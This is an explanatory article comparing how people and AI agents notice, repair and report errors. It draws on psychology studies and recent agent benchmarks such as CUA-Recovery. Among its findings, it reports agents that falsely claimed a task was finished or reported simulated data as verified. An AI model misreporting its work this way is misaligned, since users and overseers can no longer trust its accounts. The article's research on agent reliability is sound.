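# How AI agents and people handle errors, and whether newer models do it better

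## What it means to handle an error

Error management is what a person or machine does after a mistake has happened: noticing it, repairing it, limiting the damage, reporting it and learning from it. Organisational psychologists have written about it since the early 1990s. It became a practical matter for AI when language models went beyond answering questions and began to change files, bookings and customers' accounts over tasks of many steps. A reader can doubt a chatbot's wrong answer, but a wrong change to an account remains after the conversation ends, and later steps build on it. How much work people can hand over therefore depends on both how often these systems make mistakes and what they do afterwards, but the usual test scores don't separate the two.

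### Models, agents and scaffolds

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. The model alone takes in text, produces text and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can output a request to use a tool but cannot run the tool itself. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the tools, stores memory and calls the model in a loop.

Many writers call this software a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, covering both the instructions and the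 loop, is more useful for discussing errors because both affect what information the model receives.

On each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal and the record so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a search or a database change. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a step limit. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write this as a_{t+1} ~ π(· | g, τ_{≤t}), where the next action is drawn from a probability distribution π that depends on the goal g and the record τ up to step t. If the record holds no sign that something went wrong, the agent can find out only by calling a tool whose result shows it.

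*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a telephone company in which an agent can read and change customer records while a second AI model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. One of the agent's tools, `enable_roaming`, takes a customer number and a line number and switches on roaming, the use of mobile data abroad, for that line. Suppose a customer abroad has no data, and the account has two lines, the customer's own and a daughter's. The agent enters the daughter's line number, and the tool switches on roaming for her line and returns a success message. The wrong line and the success message come from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a test of how agents repair mistakes. The message is accurate because the call was valid and the tool carried it out, but the agent chose the wrong line.

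### Errors, failures and recovery

An error is a wrong action, belief or resulting state during a task, which the agent may still put right. A failure is a task that ends without meeting its requirements. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* (Van der Byl and Vredenburg, 2023) points out that not every error leads to failure and that failures often combine several errors, which leaves time to catch one before it causes harm. If the agent switches on roaming for the daughter's line by mistake, then notices, switches it back and switches on roaming for the right line, it has made an error but the task has not failed.

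Researchers who study people define "error" differently from researchers who study machines. Duan and colleagues follow computer engineering and define an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to failure. *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* (van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, 2005) defines it as an action that unintentionally departs from a plan or goal. Under that definition, a worker who knowingly skips a safety check commits a violation rather than an error.

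Wasted effort is a borderline case. Duan and colleagues count it as an error when an agent keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new. Van Dyck and colleagues observe that an inefficient route still reaches the goal, but is less efficient than most people, and certainly companies, expect. A study that counts fruitless clicking will find more errors, and probably more that resolve themselves, than one that counts only wrong entries in a database.

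Recovery means returning to a correct course after an error, and here the criteria vary even more. In a flight search that Duan and colleagues annotated, the agent selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" into it, recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. They record separately when the error, the recognition and the recovery occur. To count as a recovery, the agent only has to resolve the local problem on its own, by undoing the step or finding another valid path. Dokme and colleagues call a recovery complete only if, among other things, the agent undoes the wrong effect, finishes the task and tells the user, if there is one.

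Correction is narrower. It means fixing the specific wrong effect, and an agent can get back on course without doing so. For example, it could switch on the correct line and get the customer back online, but still leave the daughter's phone roaming.

### Prevention and management

Error prevention means trying to block wrong actions. Error management, as van Dyck and colleagues describe it, means accepting that some will get through anyway and planning for what happens afterwards. Their examples include the Undo function in software, the containment shell around a nuclear reactor, and cross-checking in the cockpit, which catches a slip before it does harm. For the telephone company, prevention might be a rule that the agent reads the number back to the customer before changing anything. Error management would require checking the account after the change and having a tool that can switch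 roaming off again.

An organisation needs to both prevent errors and repair them, partly because some effects can't be undone. But strength in one can weaken the other. Van der Byl and Vredenburg studied Suncor Energy, a Canadian oil company that paid a record fine of $675,000 in 2009 after failing to install promised pollution-control equipment and to tell the regulator in good time. From interviews with employees and outsiders, they describe a culture of moving quickly and fixing problems later, and conclude that it contributed to preventive processes that were informal, misapplied or missing. A single company can't show how common this pattern is, but the case does suggest that people who deploy an agent with a good record of repairs might become careless about what they let it access.

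### The chain of error management

The first step is noticing the error, or error awareness. In the roaming case, the success message is misleading. The customer's phone still has no data, and the line number in the call doesn't match the phone number the customer gave. To notice the error, the agent has to compare parts of the record or look up the account again. When Anthropic tests agents, it likewise separates what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

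The next step is to find the cause. A phone can lack data because airplane mode is on, because the customer has switched data off, or for many other reasons. Barres and colleagues built their telecom tasks from 15 groups of such faults. An agent that notices the missing data but wrongly blames the phone will take the customer through the settings menu, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

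To repair this error, the agent must switch the customer's line on and the daughter's line off. Nobody in the conversation will ask about the daughter's line, so the agent will switch it off only if it connects the customer's complaint to its own earlier action.

The agent must also tell the people affected what happened. If the daughter's phone ran up charges before the repair, the customer can't dispute them without knowing what caused them. The agent must then finish the original request, because the customer is still offline after it has apologised and restored the account.

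The last link is learning, and people and current agents differ most in how they do it. A person who has changed the wrong line once tends to check the next time. An agent can do the same within one conversation, because the mistake is in its record. But the model starts afresh in each new conversation, so a lesson lasts only if the scaffold stores a note and feeds it back later, or if the developer uses the episode in training. Organisations have a similar problem. Van Dyck and colleagues argue that employees benefit only from their own errors unless people talk about errors openly.

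Real episodes don't always include every link or follow this order. A technician may restore service before working out the cause. Duan and colleagues recorded 725 recoveries, and 172 of them had no visible moment of recognition. The agent that switches between two product pages, for instance, may pick the right product and move on without any sign that it had diagnosed the loop.

### What success rates leave out

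Let e be the share of tasks on which an agent makes at least one error, and q the share of those tasks that it passes anyway. Its success rate is then

s = (1 − e) + e·q.

Two agents can have the same success rate even if one handles errors much better. An agent that errs on 10% of tasks and never repairs anything succeeds on 90%, as does an agent that errs on 50% and rescues 80% of those. If harder work made each err on ten more tasks in every hundred, and their repair rates stayed the same, the first would fall to 80% and the second only to 88%. A rise in success from one model to the next could also come entirely from fewer errors, with no change in error handling.

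The quantity q is also an imperfect measure of repair, because a test can pass while an error it doesn't check for remains. Barres and colleagues score their telecom tasks only by assertions, which are small programmed checks on the final state, such as whether the customer's service is connected. That check passes even if the daughter's line is still roaming. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, Dokme and colleagues found the original error still in place in 40 of 84 runs that passed. Tests can also fail a run that served the user well. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result, but the test marked the run as a failure.

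Measuring error handling requires separate counts of errors, corrections and reports to the user, which most tests of agents don't provide.

### Comparing people with AI

The most direct way to compare people and agents is to give them the same task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel, cites one such comparison on AI research engineering, in which agents did better than people at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour tasks. These comparisons are expensive and soon out of date, and the agents in that one are already several releases old. They also tend to record only who finished and how well, so they don't show whether people did better on the longer tasks because they made fewer mistakes or because they repaired more of them. People and agents also rarely work under the same conditions, since they differ in their tools, background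 knowledge and use of time.

Another approach is to measure how success rates change with task length, defined as the time a skilled person needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best software agents then available succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Those figures are out of date, but even two such points give some indication of how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and researchers can draw the same curve for people. From the curve they can estimate the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. But very different behaviour can produce the same curve. A constant hazard rate could come from an agent that repairs none of its errors or from one that repairs a constant share of them. Long tasks may also differ from short ones in kind, in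 which case the curve partly reflects the choice of tasks.

The third option is to compare psychologists' studies of people with computer scientists' studies of agents. This draws on far more evidence, including decades of work on people, but it is the weakest comparison of the three. A detection rate for people and a recovery rate for agents may differ in what counts as an error, how long the observers waited and whether anyone was helping. Such evidence can show that people and agents both have trouble at the same link in the chain, but it can't support a claim that one is twice as good as the other.

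### Comparing one release with the next

A newer model generation is a later model in a developer's line, trained from scratch or trained further and released under a new version name, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the same model more time to think or putting it in a new product does not make it a newer generation. Some model names are aliases that a developer can redirect to a changed model, so researchers need to name a dated snapshot to identify exactly what they tested. Dokme and colleagues list their use of an undated alias for one of their models as a limitation of their study.

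The tasks must be the same because otherwise a higher score may only mean that the tasks were easier. The scaffold must also be the same because changing it can shift the score a lot even when the model stays the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where it scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The gains between models that papers report as meaningful are often 2 to 4 points.

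Papers disagree about how typical such swings are. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds using the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models using the same scaffold. It adds that most of these scores come from single runs, so nobody knows how much of the 4.9-point spread is chance. In its own tests of seven models, which scaffold did better depended on the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the scaffold's influence varies by benchmark. Its measure of how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models ranges from 0.151 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty around both.

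The scaffold can distort comparisons of error handling because it decides when to retry a call, when to shorten the record and when to stop. A scaffold that reruns every failed call will make any model look better at recovering. One that trims old messages could delete the phone number that would have exposed the mistake about the daughter's line. Using the same scaffold for both models removes the worst of this confusion, but it may suit the older or the newer model better, so it is sounder to repeat the comparison with several. Someone choosing a product may reasonably prefer to test model and scaffold together, as long as they attribute any gain to the combination.

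Two releases will make different errors even with the same tasks and scaffold. If the newer model avoids the easy mistakes, the ones it still makes are harder to repair, so its recovery rate could fall even as its error handling improves. Researchers can avoid this problem by restarting both models from the same recorded mistake, but each model then has to recover from a history it may not have produced.

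## How people notice and correct their own errors

Psychologists were counting human errors and tracking what happened to them long before AI agents existed. They found that people notice some kinds of error much more easily than others, so there is no single human detection rate.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The British psychologist James Reason sorted errors by whether they arise in forming a plan, remembering it until it is time to act, or carrying it out. He used "mistake" narrowly, to mean a fault in the plan itself. A lapse is a failure to recall the intention in time, or at all. A slip is an action that doesn't match a correct plan. *Prospective issues for error detection*, a review by Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), builds on this scheme.

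Suppose a human clerk takes the call from the customer whose phone has no data abroad. Hitting a wrong digit in the line number is a slip. Forgetting to switch roaming on after looking up the account is a lapse. If the clerk believes that the daughter's line is the customer's, entering its number is a mistake, even though the clerk types exactly what they intended.

The scheme helps explain which errors people notice. People check an action by comparing what happened with what they intended. After a slip the two differ, so a typist, for example, can often tell they hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. After a mistake the two match, because the person did what they meant to do, and only an unexpected result or another person can expose the error. Lapses are hard to notice because, as Alexander (1998) points out in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation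 Domain*, a person who has failed to act is unlikely to look for any effects.

### How people find out

People stop some errors before completing them. In reaction-time experiments that Blavier and colleagues describe, researchers recorded activity in volunteers' arm muscles while the volunteers chose between responses. Sometimes the muscle for the wrong response tensed too weakly to produce a movement, and the person then gave the right response. These aborted errors outnumbered completed errors ten to one, so any count of visible errors leaves out many that people stopped.

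People notice other errors through their results. To do so, they must have some expectation of the result, see the result, and connect the surprise with something they did. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, found that people most often noticed their errors because a calculation gave an extreme value. A wrong answer of a plausible size doesn't stand out in this way. Sometimes the result is that the person can't go on, as when the wrong key won't open a door.

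The other way people discover an error is by hearing about it from someone else. Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) sorted nearly 600 errors from a diary study by how people noticed them. Alexander reports that Sellen's 75 participants noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome, 11.2% from the action itself and 7.6% because something physically stopped them. Another person had to step in for 15.6%. The rest were lapses, which people noticed when something reminded them. A diary can include only errors that somebody noticed, so these percentages don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

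Onlookers tend to notice different errors from those people notice in their own actions. Blavier and colleagues cite experiments in which observers detected mistakes more easily than slips, whereas people usually detect their own slips more easily. One likely reason is that an expert onlooker can see that a plan is bad, but often only the person acting knows that they meant to press a different button.

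### Errors caught during the work

In 1984 Carl Martin Allwood published a study in which sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistical problems. They made 327 errors and, according to Alexander, detected 69% of them without help. The table's rates for each kind of error come from Panko's 2008 paper, *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*.

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share detected |
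|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a miscalculation | 62% | 83% |
| Wrong solution method | 21% | 48% |
| Higher-level mathematical error | 5% | 25% |
| Skipped step | 9% | 0% |

Alexander gives slightly higher detection rates for execution and method errors, 87% and 52%, but the pattern is the same. Execution errors correspond to slips, and the next two kinds to mistakes. People rarely skipped a step, but they never noticed when they had, so skipped steps made up 29% of the errors left in the finished solutions.

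People sometimes notice their mistakes about as often as their slips. Rizzo and colleagues (1987), whose experiment Alexander also describes, had sixteen people search a database while thinking aloud. The participants detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In one version of the task, they missed 16% of their slips and lapses and between 14% and 18% of their mistakes. In the other, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses but 32% of the mistakes they made when no familiar rule applied. People probably caught so many of their mistakes because a database answers every query, so even a bad plan soon produces a result that may look odd.

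People can notice far fewer of their errors when the work gives them no clear feedback. In a 1962 hospital study described in Alexander's review, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Staff gave medicines from a card and didn't check it again against the doctor's order. When patients reacted badly, staff attributed it to the illness. Scaling up from the observed period gave an estimate of about 51,000 errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports. Nine nurses are too few to set a general rate, but the gap between estimated errors and reports is so wide that the small sample hardly matters.

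People usually correct the errors they notice themselves. Blavier and colleagues cite a recovery rate of about 90% for such errors, which suggests that people have more trouble noticing errors than correcting them.

### Checking finished work

Errors that are still there when someone finishes a job have already escaped their maker once. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii tested what happens when people go back and look for them. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) had 72 business students build a simple spreadsheet to price a garden-sized wall. They got only 1.7% of cells wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained an error. If each of N cells has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

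P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1.7% and the 25 cells of the model solution, P comes to 35%, close to what Panko observed.

After a short lesson on checking, 19 students with a faulty spreadsheet reviewed their own work, and three found and corrected the error. Eleven of the 30 errors came from overlooking the statement that each crew had two workers. Panko suspected that the way of thinking that leads to an error also hides it afterwards. In experiments where people checked spreadsheets that researchers had seeded with errors, they missed only about half. The comparison gives his explanation some support, but the seeded errors may also have been easier to find than errors people had already missed in their own work.

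Having more people check for errors helps, but less than one might expect. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave sixty students a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. Working alone they found 63%, and in groups of three they found 83%. If each student had had the same 63% chance of finding every error, independently of the others, three together would have found about 95%. The groups found fewer because some errors are hard for everyone to find. The group meetings turned up no new errors. They only pooled what members had found alone, and one group lost an error that a member had already found.

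Detection rates also differ between tasks. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that proofreaders caught 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. People inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of errors on average across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, while people working alone to inspect program code found only 20% to 40%. Even within one task, rates vary widely between errors. Experienced developers looking for 14 different errors in a spreadsheet detected three of them less than 10% of the time.

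Telling people to check their work doesn't ensure that they catch their errors. Allwood and Montgomery told some participants to check each step before going on. The instruction eliminated only nine errors, and people tended to check in a routine or superficial way.

### Errors in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have observed flight crews using a framework called threat and error management, which Merritt and Klinect (2006) compare to defensive driving. A threat is something outside the crew's actions that makes a flight harder, such as bad weather, while an error is a mistake the crew makes. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) assume that crews face both every day and that how they manage them is what matters.

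The observations come from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained experts sit in the cockpit on normal flights. The experts record each error and how the crew dealt with it, and crews do not risk punishment for what the experts see (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999, *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations*). The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 73% of flights in the first audit involved at least one threat.

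Even crews who broke no rule deliberately made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight in the pooled archive of these audits, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The average was 3.9 on flights with one deliberate breach and 7.5 on flights with two or more, although all these flights met about the same number of threats. Crews who broke more rules also mismanaged more of their errors. Breaking rules may remove the checks that would have caught an error, or some crews may be careless in both respects, but the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

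Most flights on which a pilot errs land without incident, partly because the pilot isn't the only one who can catch the error. Alexander analysed US aviation incident reports to see who had caught each error. The reports contained many lapses and mistakes but few slips, probably because pilots correct slips before there is anything to report. Air traffic control had to intervene in most of the lapses and mistakes. This fits the laboratory results, but a detection rate can't be calculated from incident reports because they leave out errors that pilots fixed without reporting them.

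### Fixation on a wrong diagnosis

People who have settled on a wrong explanation often interpret new evidence to fit it. Psychologists call this fixation, and it makes mistakes in diagnosis especially persistent. Blavier and colleagues report that operators readily detected their own errors of execution, but an outsider with a fresh view of the situation was needed to detect errors of diagnosis.

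On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. An instrument also showed a high water level in one part of the system, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They attributed the high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve to other causes. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had someone close a backup valve, which stopped the leak. By then the reactor core was severely damaged, and about half of it melted.

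The operators had enough information and were acting on what they saw. But each action made sense under their wrong diagnosis, so none felt like an error to them, while the newcomer had no earlier diagnosis to defend.

Someone who notices another person's error can help correct it only if others listen. When Panko and a colleague watched students build spreadsheets in teams, they found that for certain errors, teams often ignored a member's correct warning. They named these Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Groups were good at removing errors that are obvious once pointed out, but very poor at removing Cassandra errors.

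### Training people to manage errors

In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, and the trainer tells them to expect errors and learn from them. Most training instead tries to prevent errors. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Nina Keith and Michael Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that compared error management training with error-avoiding instruction or with exploration in which the trainer did not encourage learning from errors.

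Learners who had the error management training performed better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. The benefit appeared mainly after training rather than during it. It was largest, at 0.80 standard deviations, on tasks that differed in structure from the ones people had practised, where a memorised procedure is least useful. The outcome measured was performance, so the result doesn't establish that learners noticed a larger share of their errors. They may have understood the task better, or been less upset when something went wrong.

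Professions that most need training in managing errors were slow to agree on how to teach it. Thomas and Petrilli (2004) studied error management among airline pilots and judged that the field was still some way from defining best practice.

### Probabilities from reliability handbooks

Engineers assessing a nuclear plant need to know how likely an operator is to make an error at each step of a job. Many have taken these probabilities from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. In its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, multiplies it by a factor for conditions such as stress, and then adjusts for the chance that someone catches the error in time.

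Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator who ticks off items on a short checklist has a 0.001 basic probability of skipping one, and that a colleague making a routine check with written materials has a 0.1 probability of missing an error. They had few records from working plants, so they extrapolated from other industries, military work and simulators, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The figures therefore have wide uncertainty bounds.

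The adjustments matter as much as the basic values. In the part of the handbook that Panko reproduces, moderately high stress doubles the error probability of a skilled worker following a set procedure. If the work requires diagnosis and decisions, the same stress multiplies the probability by 5, or by 10 for someone with less than six months' experience. For such work, a 1% error probability in calm conditions rises to 5% or 10% in an emergency. Very low stress also doubles the probability.

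A 10% miss rate for a checker is far lower than the 60% to 80% of errors that lone code inspectors miss, but the tasks are very different. Someone confirming that a valve is shut knows exactly what the right state looks like, while a code inspector has to work it out.

### What the human baseline can bear

Experience reduces errors less than most people expect. Panko cites studies in which inexperienced people made about twice as many errors as experienced ones. In an experiment on spreadsheet checking, experience made people faster but didn't help them find more errors. The situation may matter more than experience. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, Reason argued that the situation is at least as important as the person's state of mind in triggering errors, and that it can make detection more likely.

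Software companies catch more errors by adding checks. Inspection teams find 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of code, and later testing finds more. According to Panko, developers remove roughly 90% of errors before delivery. But testing took between 27% and 34% of all development resources in 84 projects at 27 organisations.

An AI agent that detected 60% of its errors would therefore do better than a lone code inspector, match a lone spreadsheet checker and do much worse than a student catching slips in arithmetic. Each comparison would hold only if the agent faced similar errors and got similar feedback. An organisation deciding whether to hand work over to an agent needs to know its staff's error rate when they work with colleagues, checklists and tests, which can be far lower than the rate for any of them working alone.

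## Whether AI agents notice their own errors

An agent that hasn't noticed an error can fix it only by accident, so researchers have tried to measure noticing separately from repair. They need to know where an agent went wrong, and then they look for signs in what it writes or does next that it has recognised a problem. The most detailed test of this kind covers computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and in some cases a command line.

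### Restarting agents after their own mistakes

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that agents had made themselves rather than planted errors. The researchers started from MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a simulated personal computer with 17 applications such as email, banking and a shared calendar. They joined these tasks into longer ones in which the agent had to find a value in one part and use it in another. A program then carried out each long task correctly and recorded the right value at every stage.

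Six agents attempted the tasks, and Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs. They compared each run with the recorded values to find the root cause of the failure. They defined this as the earliest action that the agent took while it could still have completed the task and that it never undid. Human annotators checked the results. In one run, the agent EvoCUA-32B had to order a trophy for each of ten award categories listed in a document, but it counted nine categories and ordered nine trophies. The root cause is the miscount, since the order went through as the agent intended.

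The researchers then replayed each failed run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent continue for up to 100 more steps. The agent received the task and the history so far, with no warning that anything was wrong. Experts had already repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each history contained a single root cause. This produced 2,250 starting states across 100 tasks.

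To judge awareness, an AI model read the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the restart, together with a person's description of the error. It counted the agent as aware if the agent said that something had gone wrong earlier, or decided to check or redo earlier work because it suspected a problem. A vague suspicion was enough, even if the agent didn't identify the actual error, but the measure misses an agent that notices only after the third passage. Hu and colleagues compared their judge of completed tasks with human judges, but report no such comparison for the judge of awareness.

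### How often the agents noticed

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any distance from the root cause. Full recovery was rarer, with the best result from GPT 5.5, which completed the task in at least one of three runs from 25.5% of its starting states at one distance. The table gives each agent's lowest and highest results across the six distances. Both success columns count a task as completed if at least one of three runs succeeded. The clean-start figures are for the original, shorter MyPCBench tasks.

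| Agent | Starting states | Success from a clean start | Awareness after restart | Success after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

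Agents that were good at the tasks weren't reliably good at noticing their own errors. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 66.9% of tasks from a clean start but noticed only 7.8% to 18.5% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B succeeded on 5.1% and noticed 14.1% to 26.1%. But each agent faced only its own errors, and a strong agent's errors are probably harder to notice, so Kimi-K3 might not notice fewer than OpenCUA-72B if both faced the same ones.

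The strongest agents had the fewest failures to test. Claude Opus 4.8 had 139 starting states spread over six distances, so its peak of 44.0% is based on a few dozen states at most.

### Errors that never entered the test

CUA-Recovery includes only errors that had already led to failure. If an agent opens the wrong file and closes it two steps later, the test leaves that error out. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, catches and repairs 60 of them as it works, and fails because of the other 40. If it notices 8 of those 40 after a restart, its awareness score is 20%, even though it caught most of its errors the first time.

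Studies that also count errors in successful runs find that agents notice more of their errors. Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in browser and desktop tasks, and agents visibly recognised and recovered from 553 of them, or 39%. Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it. The share of errors they noticed must be at least 39%, because this count excludes any that they recognised but failed to resolve.

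*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and AI judges then checked whether the agent acknowledged it in its later reasoning. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never did. In most of the others, it acknowledged the mistake only after an error message. Agents caught the mistake when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven.

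The awareness figures in CUA-Recovery measure how often an agent notices, on a second attempt, an error that made it fail on the first, so they don't show that agents miss most of their errors. This also makes them hard to compare with human detection rates, such as the 69% in the statistics experiment, which covered all the errors people made.

### Errors that show late

Many errors in CUA-Recovery gave no clear sign until many steps later. The median delay between the root cause and the first explicit evidence was 17 steps, and the delay was at least three steps for 78.1% of errors. In 60% of the 602 failures with explicit evidence, that evidence first appeared at the final step. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to place his usual order with a restaurant chain. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent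 wrongly reported that it had finished.

The kind of error partly explains the delay. Faults of planning and perception, such as using records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity, made up 57.3% of root causes. Stopping too early or running out of steps made up another 23.5%. Only 19.1% were faults of execution, such as clicking the wrong button, which usually show in the next screenshot. Like a person with a faulty plan, an agent that has miscounted the categories as nine will treat an order for nine trophies as correct.

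By the time a sign of an error appears, the agent may no longer have the information it needs to interpret it. The agents in the test kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 20 more steps the page listing ten award categories would have dropped out of an agent's context, while the wrong quantity remained in the order. The agent could then find the miscount only by reopening the document, which it would do only if it already had some doubt.

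Hu and colleagues restarted agents only at points before the explicit evidence of an error had appeared. The agents therefore had to infer the error from weaker clues or go back and check work that looked sound. Their low scores partly reflect how little evidence they had. The researchers didn't test people from the same points, so we don't know how much anyone could have noticed.

### Evidence that agents overlook

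Agents can also miss errors when the evidence is visible. In another CUA-Recovery run, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent described the command as still running and chose to wait 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents never mentioned the contradiction in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in 7. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

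An AI model did the annotation behind these counts, and the researchers have no measure of its agreement with human annotators. They also studied only failures, so the counts exclude any run in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded. Even so, a lack of information does not easily explain the 41 runs in which nobody mentioned the contradiction.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which agents met faults in their tools, such as a service that timed out. The agents were much more likely to detect a fault when the tool returned an explicit error. Models trained to reason at length before acting took more actions than closely related models without that training, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often overall. Because the faults were in the tools rather than in the agents' own decisions, these results are only indirect evidence about whether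 agents notice their own errors. They do suggest that more reasoning won't necessarily help an agent that has received no warning.

Agents also depend on outside signals in software work. Rahman and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of software-engineering cases, yet the agents solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error reports exposed what they had missed. In terminal tasks, where feedback was poorer, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. How well an agent appears to handle errors therefore depends heavily on the feedback its environment provides.

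### Judging one's own work

Models seem to find it easier to spot errors in someone else's work than in their own. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, tested 12 models on 968 conversations in which an AI assistant uses tools to help a user. The researchers planted errors by both the user and the assistant. Models performed much worse when they had to find and repair mistakes in their own earlier turns than when they diagnosed errors in a conversation between others. They identified the user's errors reliably but struggled with the assistant's.

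Part of the drop may come from requiring models to repair the error as well. The errors were also planted, and models may treat mistakes presented as their own differently from mistakes their own reasoning produced. If the difficulty carries over to real errors, though, an agent could misjudge its own record even when it can recognize the errors in it.

### Noticing more and recovering less

In CUA-Recovery, agents sometimes recovered less often even as they noticed more of their errors. EvoCUA-32B noticed 24.7% of its errors immediately after the root cause and 30.4% after 15 steps, while its success rate fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. Between 20 and 25 steps, the share of errors GPT 5.5 noticed rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its success rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%.

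Hu and colleagues suggest that as an error's effects spread, the error becomes easier to notice but harder to trace and undo. Suppose an agent copies last year's sales figure into a spreadsheet by mistake, calculates a total from it and puts the total in a report. The total may look odd, giving the agent another chance to notice the error. But the agent now has to correct the figure, the total and the report, and it may no longer have the screenshot from which it took the wrong figure.

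The explanation is plausible, but the data only weakly support it. Awareness fell for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B between 20 and 25 steps. The set of failures also differs at each distance, because the researchers dropped a run once it had ended or its error had become explicit. The strongest agents had very few starting states, so Claude Opus 4.8's drop in success from 7.7% at 20 steps to zero at 25 is a change of only one or two states.

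### What noticing adds

Hu and colleagues also found that the six agents succeeded, on average, in 15.6% of runs in which they noticed the error and 12.2% of runs in which they didn't. Every agent succeeded more often when it noticed the error, but by only 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of its consequences.

Some agents that succeeded without noticing the error may have just needed more steps. Running out of steps counted as an error and accounted for 12.7% of root causes. The restart gave the agent up to 100 more steps, which could be enough to finish the job. Other agents may have noticed the error after the three passages that the judge read. Both possibilities would make noticing look less useful than it is. But errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to repair, which would have the opposite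 effect. The comparison can't separate these effects, because the researchers didn't control which agents noticed.

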